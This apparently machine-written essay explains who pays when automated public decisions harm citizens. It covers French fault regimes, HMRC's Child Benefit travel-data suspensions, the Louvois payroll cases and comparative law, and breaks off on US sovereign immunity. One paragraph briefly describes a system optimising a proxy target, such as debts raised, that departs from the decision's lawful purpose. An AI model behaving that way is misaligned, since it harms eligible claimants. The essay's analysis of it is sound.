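# Who pays when an automated public decision harms a citizen: service fault, personal fault and no-fault liability

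## How an automated public decision harms someone, and who could be made to pay

Public bodies now use software to make or prepare many of their decisions about who gets a benefit, a visa or a tax demand. An automated public decision is one that software makes, or largely determines before an official signs it. The agency is the public body that uses the system and issues the decision in its own name. The developer is whoever designed, trained or supplied the system, usually a private company and sometimes another public body. Some automated decisions are wrong, and people lose money, a home or their health as a result. French law has three distinct answers to who should bear that loss, and it separates them clearly enough that its terms are useful for discussing other countries too.

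Even the governments that run such systems have trouble counting them. *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by three French government inspectorates, counts more than 140 AI products in central government, based on an incomplete official list. One ministry runs 74 projects and another runs none. Nine in ten big-city authorities have started AI projects, while 73% of communes with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants have none. Much of this is translation, summarising and document search, which rarely hurts anyone directly. But the health and welfare bodies also mine data to detect fraud, and up to 40% of public staff may be using unapproved AI tools, according to a 2025 survey of local government. Elsewhere in Europe, the UK uses automatic detection of sham marriages and a Dutch tool scores the risk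 of employment sponsorships, according to Ștefan's *Administrative Responsibility for the use of AI in Public Administration* (2026).

### From the rule to the letter

A British case that auditors later examined shows how an automated decision can harm people. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK to qualify. Some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office, the interior ministry, match claimants against airline passenger records, first in a 2024 pilot and then at scale from August 2025. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 59% of them, or about 14,000 claimants, were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The National Audit Office's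 press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a lower figure of over 8,000, probably because it leaves out 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored after a payroll check.

Harm can begin when someone turns a legal rule into code. Entitlement to Child Benefit depends on whether the claimant is ordinarily resident in the UK. Passenger records could not show that, so HMRC's data match looked for absences of 12 weeks or longer. Such an absence is a reasonable prompt for questions, but problems start when it replaces the legal test. Similarly, if a statute counts income month by month and the code divides the annual figure by twelve, the code misapplies the statute to every seasonal worker it assesses, thousands of times over. In the Netherlands, the tax authority scored recipients of childcare benefit for fraud using indicators that turned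 out to be discriminatory, and harsh rules let it reclaim the whole benefit over an innocent mistake. Settings can also change unintentionally. HMRC's pilot looked back 12 months, but the rollout looked back five years, which HMRC had not planned and discovered only after the rollout had begun.

The travel data came from passenger details that airlines send before departure, so it included people who planned to fly but never did. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother who was recorded as taking a flight she never checked in for; she was in hospital with sepsis. Other people flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, which the data match did not cover. Residents of Northern Ireland who returned over the land border from Ireland were not recorded as coming back. HMRC should have expected these errors, since the Home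 Office had advised it that travel data alone could not settle residency.

Even with clean data, a tool that sorts people by likelihood will catch some who merely resemble the group it is looking for. These people are false positives, meaning that the system wrongly flags, refuses or charges them. In the pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs of a UK job and dropped those matches, and HMRC still found only 61% of the remaining cases ineligible. It counted this as a success because the rate for its other Child Benefit enquiries is about 50%. Loosening the criteria catches more ineligible claimants, but it also produces more false positives. False positives can occur without anyone making a mistake, so they are a difficult case for any rule that ties payment to fault.

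A system can also cause harm through misaligned behaviour, which means that it optimises for a target, such as debts raised or cases closed, that departs from the lawful purpose of the decision. HMRC tracked compliant and non-compliant claims and losses prevented, but did not directly measure how claimants fared. This was a management failing that did not involve machine learning, but it could easily carry over into software. HMRC ended payments to people who did not answer its letter, and a model trained on those terminations as examples of fraud would learn to identify people who do not answer letters.

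The official at the end of the chain ought to catch such errors. HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making and that staff made each suspension by hand. That may be so, but suspension followed as soon as HMRC opened an enquiry, and it had moved the payroll check to the end of the process because its temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. It opened 219 cases in the first week and 5,240 in the week of 20 October, several days after it had realised that something was wrong. It is doubtful that anyone exercised much judgement at that speed, and the case fits the second half of the definition above because the match largely determined the outcome. In France, Ștefan reports, the Constitutional Council held in 2018 that an agency may not rest an individual decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the oversight and validation of those responsible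 for it.

The last step is the letter. HMRC believes that most claimants got the long version, which had 14 pages and over 70 questions and had never been tested. They initially had a month to reply. Eligible parents who gave up on the form still lost the benefit, so the 38% whom HMRC classed as fraudulent or incorrect may include people who qualified. The figure probably also leaves out some people who did not qualify, because HMRC later let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

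A chatbot causes harm outside this chain, through the advice it gives. Letier and colleagues note that the French town of Plaisir used one to cut its lost calls from 55% to 8%, which is clearly an improvement for most callers. But if the chatbot tells a parent that she need not report a long stay abroad, she may then lose money through a correct decision. She has no unlawful decision to challenge, because the fault was in the advice.

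### Having the decision undone, and being paid

Most people who get such a letter want the decision undone. French law provides separate actions for annulling a decision and for compensating the harm it caused. In the action for excess of power (*recours pour excès de pouvoir*), the judge compares the decision with the law and annuls it if the two conflict. The nineteenth-century jurist Laferrière called this a trial of an act. The Revue générale du droit's *Chapitre trois- Contentieux administratif* (2021) explains that the conduct of the people involved is irrelevant. Statutes passed in 1980 and 1995 let the judge also give the agency an order, for instance to look at the application again, but the judge cannot award damages in this action. To get damages, the claimant must bring a full-jurisdiction action (*plein contentieux*). Claimants must usually have a lawyer for that action, but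 not for the action for excess of power.

Since a 2012 ruling called *Labachiche*, French judges hearing disputes over minimum-income support have determined what the claimant is entitled to, regardless of any defects in the agency's decision. A successful claimant receives her benefit, but this does not itself reimburse her overdraft charges or compensate her for weeks of worry.

HMRC's figures show how much the two remedies can differ. It reinstated and backdated payments, which is roughly what annulment achieves, and offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid compensation to 51 people, one in 275 of those it had found eligible. The payments totalled £3,200, about £63 each. HMRC pointed to the low total when the auditors asked about claimants' experience. But this is weak evidence that claimants suffered little harm, because the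 total would also be low if few people knew they could ask for compensation or few could prove a loss.

A French claimant must ask the agency for compensation before suing for damages. Under the rule of the prior decision, set out in the Revue générale du droit's *Section II* (2021), the court hears only challenges to a decision, and the claimant has two months from its notification to sue. If the harm came from bad advice or a lost file, she obtains a decision to challenge by demanding compensation and being refused.

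### What a claim needs

A claim for money requires a defendant, a ground of liability, causation and damage. *Chapitre trois* (Revue générale du droit, 2020) lists three elements: damage, a causal link and the event that gives rise to liability. This section lists the defendant separately because an automated decision can have so many possible defendants. In the Child Benefit case, HMRC suspended the payments, but the Home Office ran the match and returned five years of absences. HMRC staff agreed to drop the upfront payroll check at a workshop in May 2025, without senior approval. With another system, a private developer might also be a possible defendant.

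The ground is the legal reason why the defendant must pay. It may be a fault, which can vary in gravity and in who committed it, or, in the terms of *Les fondements de la responsabilité*, a public act that is not faulty but causes a loss the state accepts it should compensate. Automation makes the two harder to tell apart. Ștefan asks whether a lack of human oversight is a fault or only a risk, and leans towards fault, at least where the system can cause damage.

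The test for causation is whether the claimant would have suffered the loss anyway. An employee whose payments HMRC suspended can argue that the upfront payroll check would have prevented her loss. A self-employed parent who received the same letter for the same bad reason cannot, because the payroll system does not cover the self-employed.

French courts fully compensate losses that are certain, but never award more than the loss. They may not order a public body to pay what it does not owe, even if it has offered to. So once an agency backdates a benefit, the citizen can no longer claim the missed payments, which were the largest item in the claim.

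### Two rulings of 1873 and three regimes

The division between what the agency owes and what the official owes goes back to two rulings of the Tribunal des conflits, the court that decides whether a French case belongs to the ordinary or the administrative courts.

On 3 November 1871, workers at the state tobacco factory in Bordeaux pushed a wagon into the street. It knocked down Agnès Blanco, aged five and a half, and ran over her thigh, and she lost the leg. Her father sued four workers and the state, as their employer, for 40,000 francs. In its *Blanco* ruling of 8 February 1873, the Tribunal des conflits held that the Civil Code could not govern the state's liability for people it employs in public services. That liability was "neither general nor absolute" and followed special rules that varied with the needs of the service. Only the administrative courts could hear the claim against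 the state, while the claim against the four workers stayed in the ordinary court.

In *Pelletier*, decided on 30 July 1873, a general had seized a newspaper under the law on the state of siege, and Pelletier sued him, the prefect and a police officer for the copies and 2,000 francs. A recent decree, of 1870, had abolished the rule that nobody could sue an official without official permission. This seemed to allow such suits, but the judges still barred most of them. In the text that the Revue générale du droit reproduces, they observe that Pelletier alleged no personal act (*fait personnel*) by the three men beyond the seizure itself. His suit therefore attacked an administrative act, which an ordinary court could not judge. Lawyers have since distinguished the official's own fault from the fault of the service.

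Liability without fault is older than either ruling. The Revue générale du droit's *Section III* traces it to the early nineteenth century, when the state compensated property owners for damage from public works. The maxim that the sovereign can do no wrong made it hard to find the state at fault, but not to make it pay. Fault became the ordinary basis for liability only with the *Tomaso Grecco* ruling of 1905. *Blanco* mattered to all three regimes because it freed the administrative courts to build their own rules. In *150 ans de l'arrêt Blanco*, Tabuteau (2023), speaking as vice-president of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, said that state liability had widened steadily since *Blanco*, especially liability without fault.

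Service fault (*faute de service*) is a failure in how a public service worked or decided, and the agency itself pays for it. The victim normally has to prove the failure but doesn't have to identify the official responsible.

Personal fault (*faute personnelle*) is wrongdoing serious enough, or separate enough from the job, to count as the official's own. The official then owes the victim compensation. In some cases the victim may instead sue the agency, which is always solvent according to the Revue générale du droit's *Section II* (2021).

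No-fault liability is a duty to compensate without proof that anyone acted wrongly. It rests on a risk the public service created, or on equality before public burdens, the principle that a few people should not bear alone a serious and special loss caused for everyone's benefit.

### An agency with 100,000 decisions

Suppose an agency uses a scoring tool to make 100,000 benefit decisions a year and wrongly stops the benefit in 2% of them. Each of these 2,000 people loses €1,500 in total, so the harm comes to €3 million a year.

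An agency that wrongly stops payments to only about 2% of eligible people can still be wrong in a large share of its stops. If it stops 2,000 payments wrongly and 3,000 rightly, 40% of its stops are wrong, much the same as in HMRC's pilot. Some of the 2,000 people lose their payments because of a bad record or an unlawful line of code. Others are false positives of a tool that works as its developer intended, and they are just as badly off.

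What the agency pays depends on how many of them claim successfully. If one in 275 did, as with HMRC's compensation, seven people would receive a total of €10,500. The comparison is harsh because HMRC had already backdated the benefit itself, whereas the €1,500 here is a loss that nobody has yet compensated.

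## Service fault: when the agency pays because its decision was wrong

All 2,000 people who wrongly lose their benefit in the example above, including the tool's false positives, would have a claim for service fault under French law. Someone who meets the conditions for a benefit has a right to it, so stopping it is unlawful, and French courts treat an unlawful decision as a fault. The agency's carelessness matters only where it acted lawfully and still hurt someone.

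### Duty, breach, attribution, loss

The Revue générale du droit's textbook follows the civil lawyer Planiol in defining fault as the breach of a duty that already existed. The claimant therefore starts by identifying a duty, which is easiest when there is a written rule. The public health code, for example, requires a midwife to call a doctor when a delivery becomes obstructed. In 2008 the Bordeaux administrative court of appeal treated the absence of a doctor in that situation as a fault in how the hospital organised its service, unless the hospital could show a good reason for it.

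Agencies that use software have written duties too. When the state demands money, a 2012 decree requires it to show how it calculated the sum, either in the demand or in a document that the demand refers to. The Tribunal administratif de Nouvelle-Calédonie (2018), the administrative court of a French territory in the Pacific, applied this rule in a dispute over overpayments. An agency breaches the decree every time its program issues a demand that gives only a total, with no reference to a breakdown. Without a written rule, it is less clear whether a duty exists. For instance, the state committed no fault when it dropped a plan to build a waste incinerator.

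The claimant normally has to prove that the agency committed a breach, which can be a decision, a physical act, or a failure to do either. Ordinary fault is enough in most fields, though a few still require gross fault.

The claimant must also attribute the breach to the public service, and automation changes very little about this requirement. Testard (2021), in *L'administration numérique*, points out that individual officials never had the central place in administrative liability that they have in civil or criminal law. The claimant never had to name an official, so she is no worse off when a machine replaces one.

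Last, the breach must have directly caused a loss. The Tribunal administratif de Nouvelle-Calédonie (2019) stated that, for public debts other than taxes, any fault in establishing or collecting the debt can oblige the public body to compensate, but having to pay the debt is not in itself a loss. The claimant has to show a further loss, such as bank charges or disruption to her life.

### Why the victim need not explain the software

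An agency has a duty to apply the law correctly, and it breaches that duty when it takes an unlawful decision, even if no one was careless. Since the *Driancourt* ruling of 1973, this has been so even where the illegality came from a simple error of judgement.

In *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, the Conseil d'État (2022) worked out what this means for AI. The Conseil d'État both advises the government and judges cases, and it wrote this study as advice, at the prime minister's request. The study doesn't bind judges, but it is a good guide to how the court would reason.

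It can be difficult to identify what caused an automated system's error. The supplier may have chosen unsuitable training data, labelled it badly or made a programming mistake. The agency may have used the system in a setting it did not suit, skipped the retraining that the supplier prescribed, or carried on after noticing failures. An attacker may also have tampered with the system. To work out which of these caused the harm, someone may have to establish what a differently designed or maintained system would have done, which few people who have just lost a benefit could do.

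The Conseil d'État thinks AI makes the old questions of liability more complex without changing their nature. It rejects giving AI systems legal personality and assets of their own so that victims could sue them, which it considers pointless given the existing liability rules. A court can usually find the fault in the decision itself, because an unlawful decision is always a fault of the agency that issued it, with or without AI. The Conseil d'État says it is "not conceivable" to make citizens bear the risk of error that comes with any digital tool, least of all with machine learning, which always has some error rate. It finds this even more obvious when an official decides with the help of software, since nobody would excuse an agency whose staff were misled by outdated legal manuals.

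Wrong information is a fault too, whether it comes from a clerk or a chatbot. So the parent who was told by a chatbot that she didn't need to report a long stay abroad would have a claim, even though the agency was right to stop her benefit. It is less clear what she could recover, because she was not entitled to the benefit for those months. She might get back a penalty, or expenses she took on because she was counting on the money.

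The Conseil d'État calls the general principle technological neutrality, meaning that the agency's choice of tools should not affect the citizen's right to compensation. The agency may not use technical complexity as an excuse. The victim should also be able to claim from the agency alone, and leave it to pursue the developer. The Conseil d'État adds that this liability pushes agencies towards the most reliable systems. It gives no evidence for that, and an agency that ends up paying seven victims out of 2,000 would have little incentive to choose them.

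France has no statutory definition of an automated administrative decision (Lanna, *France*, 2026), but this doesn't affect a service-fault claim, which is the same however the agency reached its decision. Nyman-Metcalf describes a similar position in Estonia in Zußner and Wang's *Case 1* (2026), which compares how several legal systems would treat the same automated refusal. In a group of cases about permits to fell forest, the court in Tallinn held in 2022 that the forestry authority remained liable for its decision even if a computer program or AI had proposed it. The authority had in fact used simpler electronic tools that left its staff free to decide, so nobody has yet tested the principle there on a system that made the decision itself.

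### Results and reasonable effort

French lawyers distinguish duties of result (*obligations de résultat*) from duties of reasonable effort (*obligations de moyens*). An agency with a duty of result is at fault if it fails to produce the result. The duty to decide lawfully is of this kind, and according to the Conseil d'État, so is the duty to give correct information. Under a duty of reasonable effort, such as the state's duty to prepare for health crises, a bad outcome is not enough to prove fault, and the claimant has to show that the agency did less than it should have. According to the *Recueil Lebon*, the collection of the Conseil d'État's rulings, the state must choose its preparations for health crises in the light of current knowledge and the means it has or can call on.

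Administrative courts mostly impose duties of effort, Testard writes. They consider what resources the agency had, what difficulties it faced and whether it could have foreseen the harm, although the agency can't excuse itself just by saying that its job is hard. He thinks digital tools give courts a reason to ask more of agencies, because they multiply the possible damage, but also a reason to ask less, because they are technical and change quickly. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, is similarly flexible because it requires "appropriate" measures given the risks and the context.

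This seems to contradict the Conseil d'État's view that complexity is no excuse. The two positions are compatible if technological neutrality applies to results and the flexible standard applies to effort, but then much depends on which kind of duty the court finds. The Conseil d'État's own medical example shows how unclear that distinction can be. It argues that only the result matters to the patient, so whether a surgeon or a robot operated makes no difference to the hospital's liability. Yet, as the Revue générale du droit points out, a French hospital is not at fault merely because it failed to cure someone. A patient operated on by a robot can therefore expect the same standard as one operated on by a surgeon, but not a guaranteed recovery.

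### The Louvois cases

French courts have decided several claims about Louvois, a payroll program that the defence ministry put into service in October 2011, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The program underpaid some soldiers and overpaid others. In another answer, the ministry put its emergency payments to underpaid soldiers at nearly €35 million. It also had to reclaim money from many overpaid soldiers, according to a later answer. The court in New Caledonia heard some of their claims.

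One was from a corporal who had taken out a loan and arranged for the army to deduct €241.58 a month from his pay for the lender. Because the payroll system malfunctioned, the state paid the lender 25 instalments without deducting them from his pay, then asked him for all €6,042 at once. The Tribunal administratif de Nouvelle-Calédonie (2017) held that the state was not at fault for paying the lender. It found fault in the malfunctions combined with the army's failure to warn him that he would have to repay everything at once.

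He still had to pay the €6,042, because that debt came from his own loan and the fault had not caused it. But the court awarded him €1,500 for distress and disruption, because the lump-sum demand contradicted the terms of his loan and was bound to disrupt his family's life, and computer errors had already led to several earlier demands. Shortly before that ruling, he had filed a second claim over the same debt, this time blaming Louvois by name. In September 2017 the Tribunal administratif de Nouvelle-Calédonie confirmed the fault but refused to compensate him twice. It also found that the state was not at fault for waiting until 2016 to issue its formal demand, because it was still within the five-year limit.

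On the same day, the Tribunal administratif de Nouvelle-Calédonie ruled on a warrant officer's overpaid childcare allowance. The errors were entirely the administration's and had gone on for years. His pay had been corrected so many times that he could not have spotted the mistake. The court reduced his debt of €1,866.50 by a third. The judges did not say whether Louvois was responsible.

A former soldier did much worse in 2019. He had spent more than a year contesting what the ministry said he owed, and the state had then taken money directly from his bank accounts. The Tribunal administratif de Nouvelle-Calédonie accepted that the ministry's failings were a fault, but it halved the state's liability because he had left the army before the end of his contract, which had complicated his pay. This is an odd reason, since payroll software has to handle early departures. He had asked for €5,000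 but could prove only €260 in bank charges, so he received €130.

None of these judges asked what was wrong with the program. They inferred fault from the bad result in a few lines, much as the Conseil d'État later recommended, and refused the soldiers most of the money they claimed on grounds of causation and damage. The reasoning was the same as for human error. A 2009 ruling, reproduced in the Revue générale du droit, doesn't mention software. It concerned an armaments engineer who had told the defence ministry that he now had one dependent child instead of three. The ministry kept paying him at the higher rate for 28 months, by the court's count, and then reclaimed €8,628. The Conseil d'État found negligence and awarded him €6,000.

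The Louvois rulings support only limited conclusions, because they come from one small court of first instance, the claimants were the state's own employees, and the program calculated pay by fixed rules. A court might have more difficulty with a system that learned its rules from data.

### Testard's case for leaving the regime alone

The Louvois rulings fit Testard's thesis that digital administration strengthens the existing law of liability and needs no new regime. Agencies that use digital tools take on new duties, such as securing information systems, handling personal data lawfully and preventing algorithms from discriminating. An agency can be at fault for breaching any of these duties, and the ordinary rules on service fault can cover such breaches.

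Testard does not believe that a machine can be autonomous enough to leave nobody responsible. Somebody chose how to program the system, at the outset or while it was running, and those choices reflect a point of view. He also notes that lawyers usually describe such tools as aids to a decision, so responsibility stays with whoever decides. He concedes that this may be partly a convenient way of talking, and wonders how often an official would depart from the answer of a system that seems so much more capable. But he regards this as a question of fact for the court to settle in each case, and sees no gap in the law.

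Testard has more serious doubts about how claims would work in practice. A digital service may involve a designer, a supplier, a host and a user, and it is often unclear who does what. An agency is liable only for its own faults, and administrative courts are reluctant to hold several defendants each liable for the whole loss. An agency could therefore blame its contractors, and each contractor could blame the next. People can also conceal their part, although digital records ought to make it easier to trace each person's actions. Testard expects that some victims will struggle to find anyone to hold responsible. French data protection law allows group actions, but he thinks it is too early to say whether they help.

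The Conseil d'État's approach would resolve the first of these doubts for unlawful decisions, because the agency that issued the decision would pay no matter who caused the error. It helps much less when the victim has to prove that someone was careless.

Testard also worries that an algorithm can provide political cover for choices that nobody wants to defend in public, and that officials may feel less responsible for a decision that seems to come from a machine. He believes that liability law can prevent this, which seems optimistic when the sums are as small as €130.

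### An unlawful refusal, a wrong score and an innocent suspect

The reach of service fault depends on the kind of mistake the agency made. In Zußner and Wang's test case, a restaurant owner applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus, and the platform blocks her application and shows a message that she is not eligible, with no reason given. The case is easy because, if she met the conditions, the refusal was unlawful and the agency is at fault. She does not have to find out whether the code or the data was wrong.

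If she did not meet the conditions, she could still object under French law if the agency did not tell her it had used an algorithm. Since July 2020, a decision based on an algorithm has been void without that notice. The refusal would therefore be unlawful, and so a fault, but this would do little to help her claim compensation, because the agency would have refused her even with the notice.

A ruling by the Conseil d'État (2021) shows that a citizen may gain little from having a decision annulled for a formal defect. An employee of the education ministry had received her salary while on sick leave, on top of sickness benefit, and the ministry issued sixteen repayment demands totalling €18,640.81. A court annulled them and ordered the ministry to return the €4,722.80 it had already collected. The Conseil d'État held that when a court annuls a demand for a defect of form, the state need not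 return the money at once, because it may issue a correct demand instead. The employee's own lawsuit had also stopped the two-year limitation period on the state's claim from running. She had also won €1,000 for distress, which the minister did not contest on appeal.

Compensation is harder to get when a lawful decision relied on a wrong score. Suppose an agency has enough money to rescue 50 struggling firms and uses a tool to predict which are closest to collapse. No firm has a right to the money. The tool ranks a bakery too low, the agency passes it over, and the bakery closes. If the tool used another firm's accounts, the agency decided on false facts, so its decision was unlawful and the baker's claim is easier. But if the accounts were right and only the prediction was wrong, the agency made a lawful choice with the information it had, and the courts do not replace an agency's policy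 choices with their own.

The baker now has to prove that the agency was careless, for example because it skipped the prescribed retraining or kept using the tool after noticing that it misjudged small shops. He also has to show that this carelessness caused his loss. The Conseil d'État admits that the causal link may be hard to establish whenever a human comes between the system and the victim. So having an official review the ranking before signing it, which is meant to protect people like the baker, might make it harder for him to win.

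An innocent person whom a tool lawfully selects for investigation has the weakest claim. Suppose HMRC had been a French agency, and had sent out its long questionnaire but kept paying benefits until it had read the answers. An eligible parent would have kept her benefit but lost several days collecting documents, some sleep and perhaps an adviser's fee. Her eligibility would not make the selection unlawful, because an agency is allowed to check people to find out whether they are eligible.

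The Conseil d'État said that citizens must not bear a tool's error rate, but its legal reasoning does not cover her, because it rests on an unlawful decision and nobody has yet decided anything about her rights. She would need to show some other breach, and discrimination is probably the most promising. Under the *Perreux* ruling of 2009, if a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the public body must show that it had objective reasons. A parent who can show that the tool mostly selects people with foreign names therefore has a good case. A parent selected by a tool that does not discriminate must prove carelessness or rely on liability without fault, which requires a serious and special loss.

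HMRC stopped the money as soon as it opened an enquiry. Under French law, eligible parents could usually have brought the easy claim, because a court could find each suspension unlawful. They could not have done so if a statute had let the agency suspend payment on mere suspicion. A legislature can therefore move a whole group of victims from the easy claim to the hard one by widening the agency's powers.

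### What would count as carelessness

The baker and the investigated parent must each show that the agency breached a duty. In 2022 the Conseil d'État found few duties that applied specifically to users of AI, and it expected the EU's AI Act, then a draft, to add more. An agency that designs its own system would have a supplier's duties, which are heavier than those of an agency that only uses someone else's system.

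The Act, which became law in 2024, classifies systems as high-risk if they evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services. Parona, in the EU part of Zußner and Wang, thinks the restaurant owner's bonus falls outside this category. It is also debatable whether the category covers a tool that only selects claims for checking.

Article 26 requires deployers, the Act's term for those who use a high-risk system, to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs. These duties would help a claimant prove fault. She could show from an agency's records that it kept no logs or that the official who reviewed her case had no training, which is much easier than proving a general lack of care. She would still have to show that the breach caused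 her loss, and missing logs rarely cause anyone to lose a benefit. An agency that had complied could argue in its defence that it did everything the Act required.

The Act also applies in stages. Most duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. An agency cannot breach a duty before it applies, so a claimant would first have to check which duties bound the agency on the day it acted.

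Where the Act does not help, the court could develop its own standard. The Conseil d'État suggests asking whether the agency took the steps one can reasonably expect, given the state of the art and of scientific knowledge. Every user of an AI system would have a duty of vigilance, which would be stricter the more likely errors are and the more damage they do. The likelihood of errors depends partly on whether the system follows fixed rules or works by probability. A tool that sorts incoming mail would therefore need far less monitoring than one that stops benefits.

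For systems that deal directly with the public, the Conseil d'État compares this duty with the upkeep of public works. When a badly kept road injures someone, the authority has to prove that it maintained the road normally, so the victim does not have to prove neglect. If the courts extended this rule to software, claimants would be in a much stronger position, because the agency would lose unless it produced its test results and maintenance records. But the Conseil d'État says only that the two regimes are close, and Testard observes that data and algorithms lack the privileges that justify special liability rules for public works.

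### The Dutch rule on annulled decisions

Dutch law treats unlawfulness and attribution as separate questions, while French law merges them. Under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, a defendant is liable only if the act was unlawful and is attributable to the defendant, either through fault or because the law or generally accepted views place the risk there. A public body could in theory argue that an unlawful decision was not attributable to it because it had misread a difficult statute in good faith or relied on software it had every reason to trust.

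The Dutch Supreme Court has largely ruled out that defence. In *Van Gog v Nederweert* (1991), it held that once a court has annulled a public body's decision as unlawful, the body's fault is in principle established. The claimant then has to prove only causation and loss, much like a French claimant who has shown that a decision was unlawful.

The Dutch rule depends on having a decision to annul, and software does not always produce an obvious one. Verboeket and van den Brink (in Zußner and Wang) describe a man who applied online for pandemic support in 2020. The form would not let him finish, and an on-screen message said his housing costs were too low. He took a screenshot and objected, but the authority replied that a screenshot was not a decision he could object to. In 2022 the District Court of Amsterdam held that even an email can be a decision, and that this message was one because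 it refused him the money and gave a reason. If the authority had won that point, he would have had no decision to annul and could not have relied on the attribution rule.

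## Rules that block or narrow fault claims against the state

In France and the Netherlands, a claimant who shows that a decision was unlawful has usually shown fault as well. Most other legal systems require claimants to pass a further test before they can receive compensation, as does France in a few fields. Judges and legislatures designed these tests for officials who decide one case at a time, so the purpose of each test matters when considering whether to apply it to software.

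### Gross fault in France

The French rule that a claimant must prove gross fault (*faute lourde*), a more serious failing than ordinary fault, began as a compromise. According to *State Liability*, a chapter on French law, nobody could sue over policing until 1905 or over the tax authorities' work until 1962. Requiring gross fault let the courts allow such claims while still taking into account how difficult these activities were. Judges and scholars also argued that public bodies deserve some indulgence because they act for the common good, and that fear of liability might make them too cautious.

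The courts have since dropped the requirement to prove gross fault in most fields, including medical treatment in 1992 and prisons in 2007. They dropped it for tax in the 2011 *Krupa* ruling, which matters here because tax offices issue so many automated decisions. If a program wrongly charges a taxpayer, the taxpayer now needs to prove only ordinary fault.

Claimants must still prove gross fault mainly in cases about judicial decisions, regulators and internal security. In security cases, the test depends on the kind of mistake. In 2018 the Conseil d'État rejected a claim by the family of a man killed by the terrorist Merah, because it found no gross fault in the monitoring of Merah, although the interior minister had admitted mistakes. Yet in 2016 it had advised that ordinary fault was enough when a prefect wrongly ordered a counter-terrorism search. If the police used software to score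 terrorism risk, an innocent person searched because of their score would therefore have an easier claim than the victim of an attacker the software had missed. The legal scholar Wachsmann thinks the victim should not face a harder test, because judges can already consider the difficulty of the task when they decide whether there was a fault. This seems right, since French courts do that in other areas.

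### England: an unlawful decision is not a tort

English courts can quash an unlawful decision, but unlawfulness alone does not entitle anyone to damages. The House of Lords stated this rule in *X (Minors) v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995). The claimant must show that the agency committed a tort, a civil wrong the law already recognises. One tort, misfeasance in public office, applies only to officials, but it requires bad faith. Someone harmed by an agency's careless use of software will usually have to rely on negligence, which requires that the agency owed them a duty of care.

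Benefit claimants often struggle to sue for negligence when an official wrongly refuses them money. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, in the late 1980s, a man who had been refused unemployment benefit won his appeal and then sued for negligence. The Court of Appeal held that the official owed him no duty of care, because Parliament had given him a right of appeal. In *Robinson* (2018) and *N v Poole* (2019), the Supreme Court held that public authorities generally owe the same duties as private persons. But private persons rarely have to pay for carelessly causing someone financial loss unless they injured her, damaged her property or took on responsibility towards her. An agency that only runs a benefit scheme under a statute usually takes on no such responsibility.

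A citizen could argue that an agency breached a statutory duty, but only if Parliament meant individuals to be able to sue over it. The House of Lords rejected such a claim by a homeless man in *O'Rourke v Camden* (1997), partly because Parliament had created the housing scheme to benefit society as a whole. The Human Rights Act lets courts award damages for breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights, but only when necessary to give the victim just satisfaction.

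English courts also reject many claims early. *State Liability* cites the comparative lawyer Fairgrieve's observation that English courts sort faults into legal categories because a defendant can ask to have a claim struck out as a matter of law. An English claimant may therefore lose before anyone examines how the agency tested its software, whereas French judges decide on the whole file.

The lawyer Carol Harlow defends the English separation between liability and compensation, arguing that tort law should deal only with liability and leave compensation to legislation or voluntary payments. HMRC's small payments to Child Benefit claimants show how little people may get when the agency that made the mistake also decides what to offer.

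### Germany: a claim that starts with an official

Under section 839 of the German Civil Code, an official who intentionally or negligently breaches an official duty owed to someone must compensate that person for the resulting harm. Article 34 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, transfers this liability from the official to the public body. The German state therefore pays for an official's fault, whereas a French agency is liable for its own fault.

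Several restrictions follow from this starting point. A claim fails if the official breached only a duty owed to the general public. The claimant also loses her claim if she carelessly failed to appeal against the decision. If the official was merely negligent, she must first seek compensation from anyone else who owes it, possibly a software developer. The courts have narrowed this rule. Courts also usually find no negligence if a panel of judges has held the same conduct lawful. These limits made sense when officials paid out of their own pockets, but most still apply now that the state pays.

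If software stopped the benefit and no official made the decision, the claimant has to find negligence elsewhere, for example in how someone designed, tested or supervised the system. She doesn't have to name the official responsible. But if everyone was reasonably careful and the system failed anyway, she has no claim under section 839. In 1970 the Federal Court of Justice refused compensation for a collision at traffic lights that had shown green in both directions.

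A German federal statute of 1981 treated the failure of a technical device as a breach of duty if the device exercised public authority on its own and the same failure by a person would have been a breach. The Constitutional Court struck the statute down in 1982 because the federation lacked the power to pass it. The federation has since gained that power but has not replaced the statute. Federal law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions in some fields since 2017, but it still has no special liability rule for them.

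### The EU test of a sufficiently serious breach

EU law has its own test for when a member state must pay for breaking EU law. The Court of Justice set out three conditions in *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996): the rule broken must give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and the breach must have directly caused the loss. In *Bergaderm* (2000), the court applied essentially the same test to the EU's own institutions.

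The seriousness of a breach depends largely on how much discretion the authority had. An authority with wide discretion is liable only if it "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on it, because the court does not want the prospect of damages to hinder policy-making. If the authority had little or no choice, a mere infringement may be enough to make it liable. The court also considers how clear the rule was and whether the mistake was excusable.

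The test matters to a benefit claimant only if she has a right under EU law, as a cross-border worker might have to a family benefit. If she met the conditions, the agency had to pay her, so she has a good chance of showing a serious breach by challenging the decision itself. Her chances are worse if she challenges the agency's choice of the fraud-detection method that led to the decision, because the agency probably had much more discretion over that choice.

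### Sovereign immunity in the United States

Nobody can sue the US government for damages without its consent, a rule known as sovereign immunity. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to claims over wrongs by federal employees for which a private person would be liable. It excluded claims based on discretionary functions, even where the official abused that discretion.

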